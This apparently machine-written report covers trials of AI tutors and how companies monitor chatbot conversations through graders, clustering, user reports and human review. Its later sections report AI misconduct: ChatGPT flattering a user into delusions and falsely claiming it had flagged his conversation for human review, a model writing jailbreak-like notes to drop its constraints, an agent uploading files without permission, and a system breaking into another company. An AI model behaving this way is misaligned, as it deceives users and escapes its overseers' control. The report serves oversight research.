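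An offline evaluation would have caught GPT Base's wrong answers, and a developer might reasonably have responded by making it more accurate. But if pupils scored lower on the exam because they had copied answers, greater accuracy would not have prevented the lower scores, and it might have given pupils even less reason to work through the problems themselves.

Asking the pupils would not have revealed the loss either. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, although they had not. A company that judged these programs by pupils' ratings or practice marks would have concluded that both were successful.

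### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning organisation Khan Academy, also withholds answers and asks guiding questions. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed its use in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over the two school years from 2024 to 2026. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already attended small remedial groups for 25 to 40 minutes a day. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to spend this time on Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo one click away. The other year groups continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software.

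Pupils in the chosen year groups improved by 1.3 more national percentile ranks per term, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Over a school year, the gain was about 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread), which would move a pupil from the 50th national percentile to about the 52nd. In the second year, when pupils practised more, the gain was about 0.08 standard deviations.

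Oreopoulos and Low can't separate the effect of Khanmigo from that of the exercises, because the same pupils received both. But the gain per hour of practice was similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Among pupils who had the program, those who mastered more skills improved more. Pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve more than others who had mastered a similar number of skills.

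The message records offer a likely explanation. They cover 563 pupils and about 100,000 exercise sessions in the second year. Although 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of sessions that contained a mistake. The researchers sorted the messages by type:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
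| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort message, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The bare answers may show little interest, but they are also the natural reply to a tutor that keeps asking short questions.

The paper shows that pupils used Khanmigo little throughout the second year, but their use did not fall sharply. Those still in the remedial groups had about 2.6 chats a week in both the autumn and the spring, while their weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes. These results support a weaker claim than the one made by the journalist Barshay (2026), who wrote in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that pupils "largely stopped using it" once it refused to give answers.

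The trial also does not show that withholding answers kept pupils away, because nobody had a version of Khanmigo that gave answers. In the Turkish trial, pupils sent more messages to the program that withheld answers than to the one that gave them, and the number rose with experience. Those pupils were working on problems that counted towards their grades, which may have given them a reason to ask for hints.

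Until late January 2026, pupils in the trial had to click to open Khanmigo's chat window. Khan Academy then made it open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils sent messages, which suggests that the extra click had not been much of an obstacle.

Pupils also made little use of an AI tutoring programme other than Khanmigo. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week on the programme in one district and five in another, although they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week.

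### Khan's defence of an early release

Khan Academy released Khanmigo in 2023, before anyone knew whether it would help pupils learn. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, told Barshay that he did not regret this and was confident that the release had done "no harm", because his organisation had worked to protect pupils' data, keep conversations safe, prevent cheating and reduce false statements. The release had also let the organisation learn how to improve the tutor. According to Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, Khan had already called the tutor a "non-event" for most pupils.

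The Tennessee results give Khan some support, since pupils who had Khan Academy and Khanmigo together did slightly better than the others. But the results don't establish that Khanmigo itself was harmless, because most pupils used it so little that even bad tutoring might not have visibly affected their scores. The safeguards Khan listed also concern what the tutor says and how it handles data, while the Turkish trial found harm from how pupils used the answers they were given, whether or not those answers were correct.

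Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers a larger estimate of the programme's benefit, 0.14 standard deviations. He describes it as the gain among pupils who stayed in the remedial groups for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low calculated it by scaling up the gain among all the pupils they had assigned to the programme, because those pupils were in the groups for only about 61% of the time. They did not directly compare the pupils who stayed all year, since the pupils who improved most tended to leave. The method assumes that pupils gained nothing from the programme after leaving, and if they did, 0.14 is too high. The estimate is for the exercises and Khanmigo combined.

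Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo, and Khan writes that all its partner school districts will use the new version this school year. If a pupil asks for help before trying a problem, Khanmigo now offers little more than a hint and encouragement. After a wrong answer, it appears automatically and works through the problem with the pupil. Schools can switch it off. Khan also plans to give pupils credit towards the number of correct answers an exercise requires when they redo a question with Khanmigo's help. This could increase use, but it could also encourage pupils to click through the help without reading it, which some tutoring systems try to detect.

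There is some evidence for offering help after mistakes. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested AI help within another practice program in the same district. More than 6,000 pupils took part, and they took a test a week later. The most encouraging results came from combining AI help with a rule that pupils had to master a skill before moving on, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material the pupils had practised.

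The redesign also weakens the case that Khanmigo is safe because it has done no harm so far. Pupils ignored the earlier version after most of their mistakes. A tutor that appears after every mistake will have far more influence on how pupils learn, so Khan Academy needs a new trial to find out whether that influence helps or harms them.

### A semester with a cybersecurity tutor

Over a longer course, the work can become too hard for the tutor. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) studied a 15-week introductory course at a US university in spring 2025. Students solved practical problems, such as breaking into a deliberately insecure web server. A tutor built on GPT-4o had access to their latest file and recent commands, but not to the solutions. Its instructions were to guide students with questions.

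Of the 720 students on the course, 309 took part in the study and sent the tutor 142,526 messages. Direct requests for the solution made up 3.5% of these messages, but about 19% of conversations with at least four student messages contained such a request, and about 6.5% contained more than one. These figures give a rough idea of how often real students keep pressing a tutor, which SafeTutors could not measure. Repeated requests sometimes worked. One student asked for the commands six times, with small variations, until the tutor had revealed enough to solve the problem.

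Tompkins and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the longer conversations into two styles. In "reactive" conversations, students tended to arrive confused, paste in code and error messages, and wait for the tutor to find the fault. In "proactive" ones, they asked specific questions and did more of the reasoning themselves. Students solved 87.5% of the problems they discussed reactively and 90.7% of those they discussed proactively. The gap grew from less than one percentage point in the first part of the course to 14.3 points in the last.

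This does not show that asking better questions causes success. Stronger students may ask better questions, and the difference between the two styles was not statistically significant within any single part of the course. Solving a problem with the tutor's help is also weak evidence of learning, as the Turkish trial showed.

The change in use over the semester is clearer. The share of participants using the tutor rose from 83% in the first part of the course to 90% in the second, then fell to 59% in the last. Of the 293 whose survey answers the researchers analysed, 57.3% said they had stopped using it or cut back. Their most common reason was that it was poor at harder problems. Others complained that it repeated itself or was wrong, and 11 said they had outgrown it. Students who worked more proactively trusted it less.

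A pilot in the first month would have missed most of this decline. The tutor's instructions stayed the same, but the problems became harder and the students more skilled. The study probably understates dissatisfaction, because it included only students who finished the course and completed the survey.

### Surprises in what pupils did

Testing these tutors on prompts could have revealed some of their faults, including GPT Base's wrong answers. The more important surprises came from the pupils, who copied the replies, grew tired of them or never asked for any.

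Most of these behaviours could have been imagined in advance. Teachers in Google's LearnLM workshops had worried about cheating and dependence, and Bastani and colleagues designed GPT Tutor to prevent copying. Earlier research had also found that pupils made little use of educational software when they had a choice. But people lacked measurements, and some reasonable guesses about the details were wrong. For example, opening Khanmigo automatically seemed likely to increase its use, but did not.

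The behaviours were also common, so developers could have detected them in a small trial. A few classes would have been enough to show that pupils rarely ask a tutor for help. Harm to exam results is harder to detect because marks vary widely for other reasons. Bastani and colleagues needed hundreds of pupils and a control group to find a difference of five marks in a hundred.

### Cumulative effects, later versions and unsupervised use

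Each study covered limited use under particular conditions, which the table compares.

| Study | Length of use | Check on what pupils could do without the tutor | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM on Eedi | Seven weeks, in lessons that used Eedi for an hour a week | First question on the next topic, on the same day | A tutor approved every message |
| GPT-4 tutors in Turkey | Four sessions of 90 minutes | Exam at the end of each session | A teacher and another staff member kept pupils off other websites |
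| Khanmigo in Tennessee | Two school years, with about 11 hours of practice per pupil in the second | Test at the end of each term | Staff led the remedial groups |
| Cybersecurity tutor | One course of 15 weeks | None | Nobody checked replies before students saw them |

The Eedi trial can't show the cumulative effect of working with LearnLM, because the same pupil could have a human tutor in one chat and LearnLM in the next. The LearnLM Team recommends giving each pupil one kind of support for several months and then testing them with an independent exam. The Turkish exams came straight after practice, so they don't show whether the loss lasted or would have grown over a year.

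Even the Tennessee trial gives only limited evidence about longer use. In the trial's second year, pupils new to the programme gained about 0.22 standard deviations, while those using it for a second year gained about 0.09. Pupils may benefit less as they get used to a programme. But the comparison covers a small and unusual group, because the pupils who improved most in the first year were more likely to have left the remedial groups. Oreopoulos and Low treat the comparison as exploratory.

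The products also change faster than researchers can test them. LearnLM was already part of Gemini by the time the Eedi results appeared. The Tennessee paper came out in August 2026, just as schools were about to receive the redesigned Khanmigo. Newer models make far fewer mathematical mistakes than GPT-4 did in 2023, so its 51% accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate tutors are today. Pupils' temptation to copy answers is less likely to have changed.

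Of the trial conditions, supervision is the hardest to adjust for in analysis. The Eedi drafts show what LearnLM would have written next at each point, but not how a whole chat would have gone without a human tutor, because each edit affected the pupil's reply and therefore LearnLM's next draft. In the Turkish trial, pupils who wanted the answer could not switch from GPT Tutor to an ordinary chatbot, as they could at home. Some of the cybersecurity students switched to other chatbots even though the course rules forbade it, and the tutor's records could show only that they had stopped asking it questions.

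## How companies monitor conversations after launch

Outside a trial, the company behind an AI tutor has to learn what is going wrong from its records of conversations, users' complaints and the few chats its staff read. This is because nobody approves each message or gives pupils an exam after each session.

### Graders on live conversations

To monitor a known problem, a company can take the kind of grader used in offline evaluations and run it on real conversations. Staff first define the behaviour, with examples of borderline cases. People then label a sample of conversations, and the company adjusts the grader until its labels mostly match theirs. The grader then runs on all new conversations, or on a random sample if it is expensive to run. The company can count the flagged conversations to estimate how common the problem is, or have a person review each one.

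OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the second use. The company's automated systems include small classifiers, models that reason before deciding, lists of blocked terms, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. When one of these systems flags an account or a conversation, trained staff assess it in context.

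A grader can't be much more reliable than the people who define the right answer. In 2025, OpenAI asked mental health clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were acceptable, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A grader also detects only the problems covered by the definition it uses.

### Why most alarms about rare behaviour are false

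Suppose a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000. The grader has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it flags 99% of the conversations that contain the behaviour, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly passes 99% of those that don't. In a million conversations:

- 100 contain the behaviour, and the grader flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 do not contain it, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,999.

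Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, which is about one in 100. In general, if p is the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate (one minus the specificity), the share of alarms that are real is

s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

Because the behaviour is rare, p is tiny, so false alarms far outnumber real ones unless f is tiny too. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the grader would need a specificity of about 99.99%.

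At ten million conversations a day, the grader would raise about 101,000 alarms. If a person needed two minutes to review each one, the company would need about 420 people reading eight hours a day to monitor one behaviour. Raising the grader's threshold would produce fewer alarms but miss more real cases. A better option is to pass each flagged conversation to a second grader. If the second were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about half of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, two graders tend to misjudge the same conversations, such as a novelist's draft of a suicide note.

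The same arithmetic affects estimates of prevalence. The grader in the example flags 1.01% of conversations, about a hundred times the true rate. A company that knows its grader's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

But when the behaviour is rare, a small error in f makes the corrected estimate unreliable. If the company believes that f is 1% and it is really 1.1%, the formula gives a prevalence of about 11 in 10,000 instead of one. Measuring f that precisely is slow, because people have to read and label a very large number of ordinary conversations.

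Long conversations make detection easier in one respect, because the grader checks many messages. If it wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages, a harmless conversation of 20 messages should produce about two flags, so one with 17 stands out. But the novelist's harmless conversation can also collect many flags, because the grader can misunderstand every page in the same way.

### Grouping conversations to find unknown problems

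To find behaviour that nobody has defined, a company can sort conversations by similarity and look at the groups. In December 2024 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a description of its tool for this, Clio. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes down a chosen feature of it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
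2. Another program turns each of these short summaries into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and puts neighbouring ones into a group.
3. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description for the group, again without private details.
4. The tool drops groups that come from too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person.
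5. A model arranges the groups into broader ones, and staff browse the result like a map, from general subjects down to narrow ones.

Staff using Clio see descriptions of groups of conversations without reading the conversations themselves. Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations with known subjects, and it recovered the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. When Clio was run on a million real Claude conversations, web and mobile programming was the largest use, at over 10%, and education made up more than 7%.

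Clio also found misuse by a network of accounts that sent similar requests for text designed to raise websites' search rankings. No single request broke a rule clearly enough for a grader to catch it, but together they formed an obvious group. When Anthropic compared the groups with its graders' flags, it found that the graders had wrongly flagged people who pasted in their CVs for advice on job applications, and players working out fights in Dungeons & Dragons. The graders had also missed some harmful requests for translation.

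The choice of feature in the first step determines what the tool can find. If it groups conversations by subject, flattery will be spread thinly over thousands of groups, because a chatbot can flatter someone about a poem, a divorce or a business plan. To find it, staff would have to ask the model to summarise how the chatbot behaved, which requires some idea of what to look for. The minimum group size protects people with unusual problems from being recognised, but for the same reason it hides unusual problems.

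### User reports and human review

Users can report things no grader looks for, and they have done so in most of the failed launches that became public. A complaint in a person's own words can describe a new fault. The company learns much less from a thumbs-down, which shows only that something displeased someone. People also complain only about what they notice and dislike. The Turkish pupils who learned less with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, so they had no reason to complain.

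Staff who read conversations can also recognise something new, but if they read only what the graders flag, they will mostly see variations on known problems. The company therefore has to give them some random conversations as well, although rare behaviour will seldom turn up in those.

Companies can learn from one another through incident disclosure, where a company publishes a fault it has found. The table compares the methods.

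| Method | Can it find behaviour nobody listed? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Graders on live conversations | No | Anything outside their definitions |
| Grouping by similarity | Yes, if enough conversations share a feature the tool records | Rare behaviour, and behaviour scattered over many subjects |
| User reports | Yes, if users notice it and object | Harm that users enjoy or cannot see |
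| Human review | Yes, within the conversations people read | Most conversations |
| Incident disclosure | Only for the companies that read about it | Whatever the first company missed or kept quiet |

OpenAI's automated audit found calculator hacking in replayed conversations. It fits between the first two because it checks replies one at a time but doesn't need a list.

### What the graders have counted

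OpenAI published its best-known figures in October 2025, in the statement that explained its mental health tests. They are estimates of how many users showed signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
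| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 560,000 people in the first row and 1.2 million in each of the others. OpenAI warned that the conversations were hard to detect and measure, and that its estimates might change significantly as it learned more. The difficulty comes from the base-rate problem, since a grader that wrongly flagged 0.07% of ordinary users would produce the first row's figure even if there were no real cases. The two columns also differ slightly in what they count. For suicide, the share of messages includes implicit signs, while the share of users includes only explicit ones.

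The figures describe users and don't measure harm done by ChatGPT. People have suicidal thoughts for many reasons, and some of the 1.2 million may have received good advice. To learn whether the chatbot made matters worse, OpenAI would need to compare these users with similar people who did not use it, or at least count bad replies. It gave partial information on bad replies, estimating that an update to GPT-5 had reduced those that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in these three areas.

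When OpenAI checked its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 2026, it counted the model's replies instead. About 32 in every 100,000 replies encouraged emotional reliance. This happens to match the 0.03% of messages in the table, but that figure measures what users seemed to feel rather than what the model did.

### Studies of emotional use

OpenAI began measuring emotional attachment a year before it published those figures, in a joint project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers used graders to search more than three million ChatGPT conversations for signs of feeling, such as affection towards the chatbot or talk of loneliness. They also surveyed over 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI had never studied this before, and one researcher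 described the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find".

The graders found that emotional conversations were rare overall and concentrated in a small group of users. In the month-long study, researchers randomly assigned people to use text or voice. Voice made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But participants chose how much to use it, so the study can't show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use it more. Either way, a company worried about these users could try a simple remedy, reminding people to take a break. The New York Times reports that OpenAI shelved that idea for months.

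In *Who's in Charge?*, a related study that Anthropic published in January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for "disempowerment" in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used the term for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or take actions they would not otherwise have taken. For example, a user might describe a quarrel with a partner and ask whether the partner is manipulative. Claude may distort the user's beliefs if it agrees without hearing the other side, and their actions if it then writes a breakup message that the user sends unchanged.

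The team first filtered out conversations that were unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest from "none" to "severe", and the researchers checked its grades against human labels. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild forms were much more common, at one in 50 to one in 70. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

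The grades measure potential, because a transcript seldom shows what the person later believed or did. Grading errors also matter when rates are this low. If Claude wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would outnumber the real cases in a category as rare as distorted actions. Comparisons within the study are more reliable than the rates, provided errors are about equally common in the groups being compared.

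Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. The pattern reversed when users had apparently acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. A company that looked only at ratings would have counted some of the worst conversations as successes, much as OpenAI did when it tested the flattering version of GPT-4o. Among rated conversations, the share with disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. The cause could be a change in the model, in who used Claude, or in who left ratings.

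### When someone notices and nothing happens

In May 2025, a Canadian father named Allan Brooks spent most of a month talking with ChatGPT, which persuaded him that he had made discoveries that the world's fate depended on. Wilkins recounts in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Brooks believed he had found a new kind of mathematics. Brooks later gave the transcripts, which ran to over a million words, to Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI.

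Adler applied graders from the OpenAI–MIT project to a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. They flagged more than 85% for unwavering agreement with the user and more than 90% for telling him how special he was. OpenAI and MIT had published the graders in March 2025, two months before the conversations, so OpenAI had tools that could have flagged these conversations. But Adler ran the graders afterwards, so his result is not evidence that OpenAI saw a warning at the time and ignored it. The percentages would also be more informative if compared with those for ordinary conversations, in which chatbots also agree with people and compliment them.

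The New York Times article, which Khaleej Times also ran, reports that OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of distress.

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks tried to raise the alarm himself. When he realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that someone had to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for review. A few hours later it added that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was waiting for human review as a serious incident. All of this was false, because ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged anything, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email. Fortune (2025) counted these repeated false assurances among the previously unknown facts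 in Adler's analysis.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, described severe psychological harm and offered them the transcripts. After an automated screening message, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored. When he asked whether anyone had read his email, he got a general explanation of why chatbots make false statements and advice to give bad answers a thumbs-down, and a third attempt was no more successful.

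Adler has some sympathy for the support staff, who receive an enormous number of questions and mostly have no training in helping people in crisis. But a detailed account of a fault from the person it affected is the kind of report most useful for monitoring, and the company handled this one as a question about settings. Adler recommends that companies prepare their support teams for such messages and regularly test whether a chatbot describes its own abilities honestly. That test would be easy to add to a launch review.

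### The people who read flagged chats

Even with the right graders, someone has to read what they flag. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team whose job was to search millions of ChatGPT messages and who could not keep up with the disturbing material. A woman the article calls Sarah felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

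OpenAI itself says that trained people assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, under privacy and security rules. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a reviewer can judge a conversation with great care and still reach it after the crisis is over. A backlog is likely because crises are rare, so a small team would spend most of its day on false alarms.

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed the account, and some urged managers to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI's rule was to involve the police when there was an immediate risk of serious physical harm. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. Bloomberg's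 *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the police alleged that the same person had killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Townhall that after the shooting it gave the police information about the suspect's use of ChatGPT. It also told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under its revised guidelines, according to the security company Malwarebytes in *ChatGPT under scrutiny as Florida investigates campus shooting* (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called this "cold comfort". Malwarebytes also asked why a banned user could open a new account. In September 2026, people who had been present at the shooting, including students, filed thirty complaints against OpenAI and Sam Altman. They accuse the company's executives of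 putting its public image before public safety, Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. No court has yet tested the claim.

The grader and the reviewers worked in this case, and the dispute is about the threshold for calling the police. With a lower threshold, OpenAI would have reported this user, but also many people who write violent fiction or express anger they will never act on, and a visit from armed police can be dangerous. OpenAI could inform the choice of threshold by publishing how many accounts it flags for violence, how many it reports, and what the police find.

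Some safeguards act without a human reviewer. In May 2026, OpenAI reported tests of one that writes notes on warning signs in earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model receives. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Such a system acts within seconds, but its notes are not always accurate. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

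### Telling outsiders about faults

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, in which a model acts against the aims or limits its developers set. This includes models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). OpenAI published six reports the same day.

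Associated Press' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) describes two cases of concerning AI behavior. In one, an unreleased research model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. The instructions resembled a jailbreak, a message that people use to get a model to break its rules. In the other, an agent needed a web page it could cite, so it uploaded files to the internet without asking the user.

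OpenAI found all six during training or evaluation. That is a good time to find them, and other developers can now test for the same behaviour. But outsiders can learn little from the reports about what monitoring finds in live conversations. The framework is also about models that overstep their authority. ChatGPT did not escape anyone's control when it told Brooks that he was saving the world, and a tutor that does a pupil's thinking is following the pupil's request. A company could therefore disclose every case of misalignment without reporting most of the harms that worry teachers.

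OpenAI justified the framework by saying that decisions about AI should rest on evidence "people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves", but so far the company chooses most of that evidence. Nine days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that OpenAI's agents had run their own message board on a German wiki. Researchers saw signs that OpenAI staff had probably found out and shut the agents down, and the company had apparently decided not to disclose it.

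Fortune also described limits on an outside review of an earlier incident, in which an OpenAI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, but set the terms itself. They had a few days in its offices and could examine only roughly the week around the break-in. Their remit excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that week. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them voluntarily, but because they couldn't choose which weeks to examine, they could say little about what happened in the others.

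### What practitioners find difficult

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues collects the difficulties that people in the field describe. In April and May 2025 its authors held three workshops, which drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they heard and read into six kinds of monitoring:

| Kind | Question |
|---|---|
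| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Does the service run consistently? |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and of good quality? |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? |

Grading conversations mostly answers the first and fourth questions. The last question is far harder to answer from a transcript, and practitioners said they lacked measures of whether a system benefits people. They also had trouble detecting gradual drift in a system's behaviour, deception, and feedback loops between people and AI. For an adaptive tutor, drift and feedback loops are the main things to watch.

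Other barriers were organisational. Companies share little information about their data, the components of their models or their incidents. Products change quickly, trained staff are hard to hire, and a company's incentives and culture can discourage staff from looking for bad news. Records may also be split between organisations. When a school uses a tutor built on another company's model, the model's developer may see only the requests, the tutor's maker only the lessons and the school only the marks, so none of them can tell how a way of tutoring affects learning.

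The workshops left open basic questions such as who should do the monitoring, how often, how much to ask of users, and how far to trust automated checks without human review. Rao and colleagues report what practitioners said and did not measure how common each difficulty is. They found many of the papers through citations and participants' suggestions, so the collection leans towards what this community already reads. The study is still good evidence that people who monitor AI systems for a living do not have settled methods. The practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

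### The cost to privacy

Every method except incident disclosure depends on a program or a person reading what users write to a chatbot, and some users write things they have told nobody else. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' chats, some of them sensitive and personal. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) put the number of contractors in the hundreds. They read the chats to help OpenAI improve its models, not to find people in danger, but users can hardly tell the difference, and resentment of one kind of reading may well spread to the other.

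Removing names gives only partial protection. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) points out that reviewers can learn more about a person from ChatGPT's memory summaries, even after OpenAI removes the username. A summary might mention a rare illness, a job and a small town, which together could identify someone. The report also found that switching off the setting that lets OpenAI use chats for improvement does not withdraw chats that were already eligible. Constantin notes that Europe's top court has ruled that the company that collects the data has the duty to inform users.

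The loss of privacy can also make the monitoring less accurate. A person who suspects that strangers read the chats may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and so lose a place to talk about them. The graders would then count fewer cases, which the company might mistake for an improvement.

OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt messages on the user's device so that not even the company can read them. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious ones, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small and carefully vetted team. This would protect users' privacy far better than present practice. But automated systems work best on problems that somebody has already defined, and a company that cannot read ordinary conversations would find it harder to discover new kinds of harm or check how often its graders are wrong. Clio's approach, in which a model reads everything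 and staff see results only for large groups of conversations, leaves the company better able to do both, but users have to trust the company with their text.

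## How children's and pupils' use is monitored

Schools monitored how pupils used software long before it could hold a conversation. Researchers built early detectors to find pupils who completed exercises without learning from them. Newer schemes also check for distress and emotional dependence, and some alert a teacher or parent.

### Pupils who game the system

Some pupils "game the system", getting right answers by exploiting a program's help instead of thinking about the problem. They ask for hints in quick succession until the last one reveals the answer, or type 1, 2, 3 and so on until a number works. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues found that gaming was linked to poor learning much more strongly than any other off-task behaviour in the classes they studied. According to *Detecting Student Misuse of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*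 (2004), pupils who often gamed learned two-thirds as much as similar pupils who did not. Gaming may not explain the whole difference, because pupils who are lost or bored may both game more and learn less.

Baker's group described an automatic detector in *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*. It worked in four steps:

1. Observers recorded how often each pupil gamed in class.
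2. The researchers took 26 basic facts about each action from the program's log, such as how long it took and how many errors the pupil had already made on that skill.
3. A statistical model used these facts to estimate whether each action was gaming, then combined the estimates into the share of time each pupil spent gaming.
4. The researchers fitted the model to the observers' records and tested it on pupils whose data they had left out.

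On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.85 at distinguishing pupils who gamed and learned poorly from pupils who did not game. It scored 0.96 at distinguishing the same pupils from those who gamed but learned well. It was less accurate on the next year's pupils (0.76). A detector trained on a scatterplot lesson was barely better than guessing on a geometry lesson (0.55), although observers had noticed little difference in how pupils gamed. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2008) reported that a later version did work on new lessons.

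Detection was useful when it led to help. One version of the software alerted the pupil and the teacher and set extra work on the material the pupil had skipped. This halved how often pupils gamed the system, according to the Global Learning Council's *Gaming the System*. But Baker and colleagues had seen pupils teach one another new ways to game, and warned that a badly designed response would encourage pupils to fool the detector too.

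Detectors can also go out of date. Levin, Baker and colleagues, in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, compared records from 2005 and 2021 for the same mathematics program, now sold as MATHia. A simple detector trained on the 2005 records scored 0.74 on 2005 pupils and 0.72 on 2021 pupils. A detector built with XGBoost, a newer method, fell from 0.76 to 0.33, which is worse than guessing. The 2021 sample contained only 31 cases of gaming, so the exact scores are uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large fall. The researchers could not identify the cause. The program's designers had changed how it gave hints and classified errors in between, and pupils may have changed too.

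These detectors relied on a program in which every step had a known answer and every hint was a separate click, which isn't the case for an AI tutor that writes free text. A pupil can ask for the answer in any words, or keep sending "idk" until the hints add up to a solution. To detect this, a grader has to judge from the conversation how much of the thinking the pupil did. An update that changes how the tutor gives hints may make the grader less accurate, so the developer needs to recheck the grader after each update.

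### England's product safety standards

England probably has the most detailed current scheme for monitoring AI in schools. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards, mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. It replaced a shorter list, the department's *Generative AI* (2025), after just under a year. The table compares the two.

| Subject | January 2025 | January 2026 |
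|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Record prompts and replies, and alert a supervisor | The same, with high-risk alerts going to the school's safeguarding lead |
| New versions | Test for safety before release | The same |
| Cognitive offloading | Not covered | Tell teachers how often pupils ask for it and how much of it they get |
| Emotional engagement | Not covered | Report its level for each pupil, without revealing what the pupil wrote |
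| Length of use | Not covered | Record each pupil's use, and end sessions at a limit that only staff can lift |
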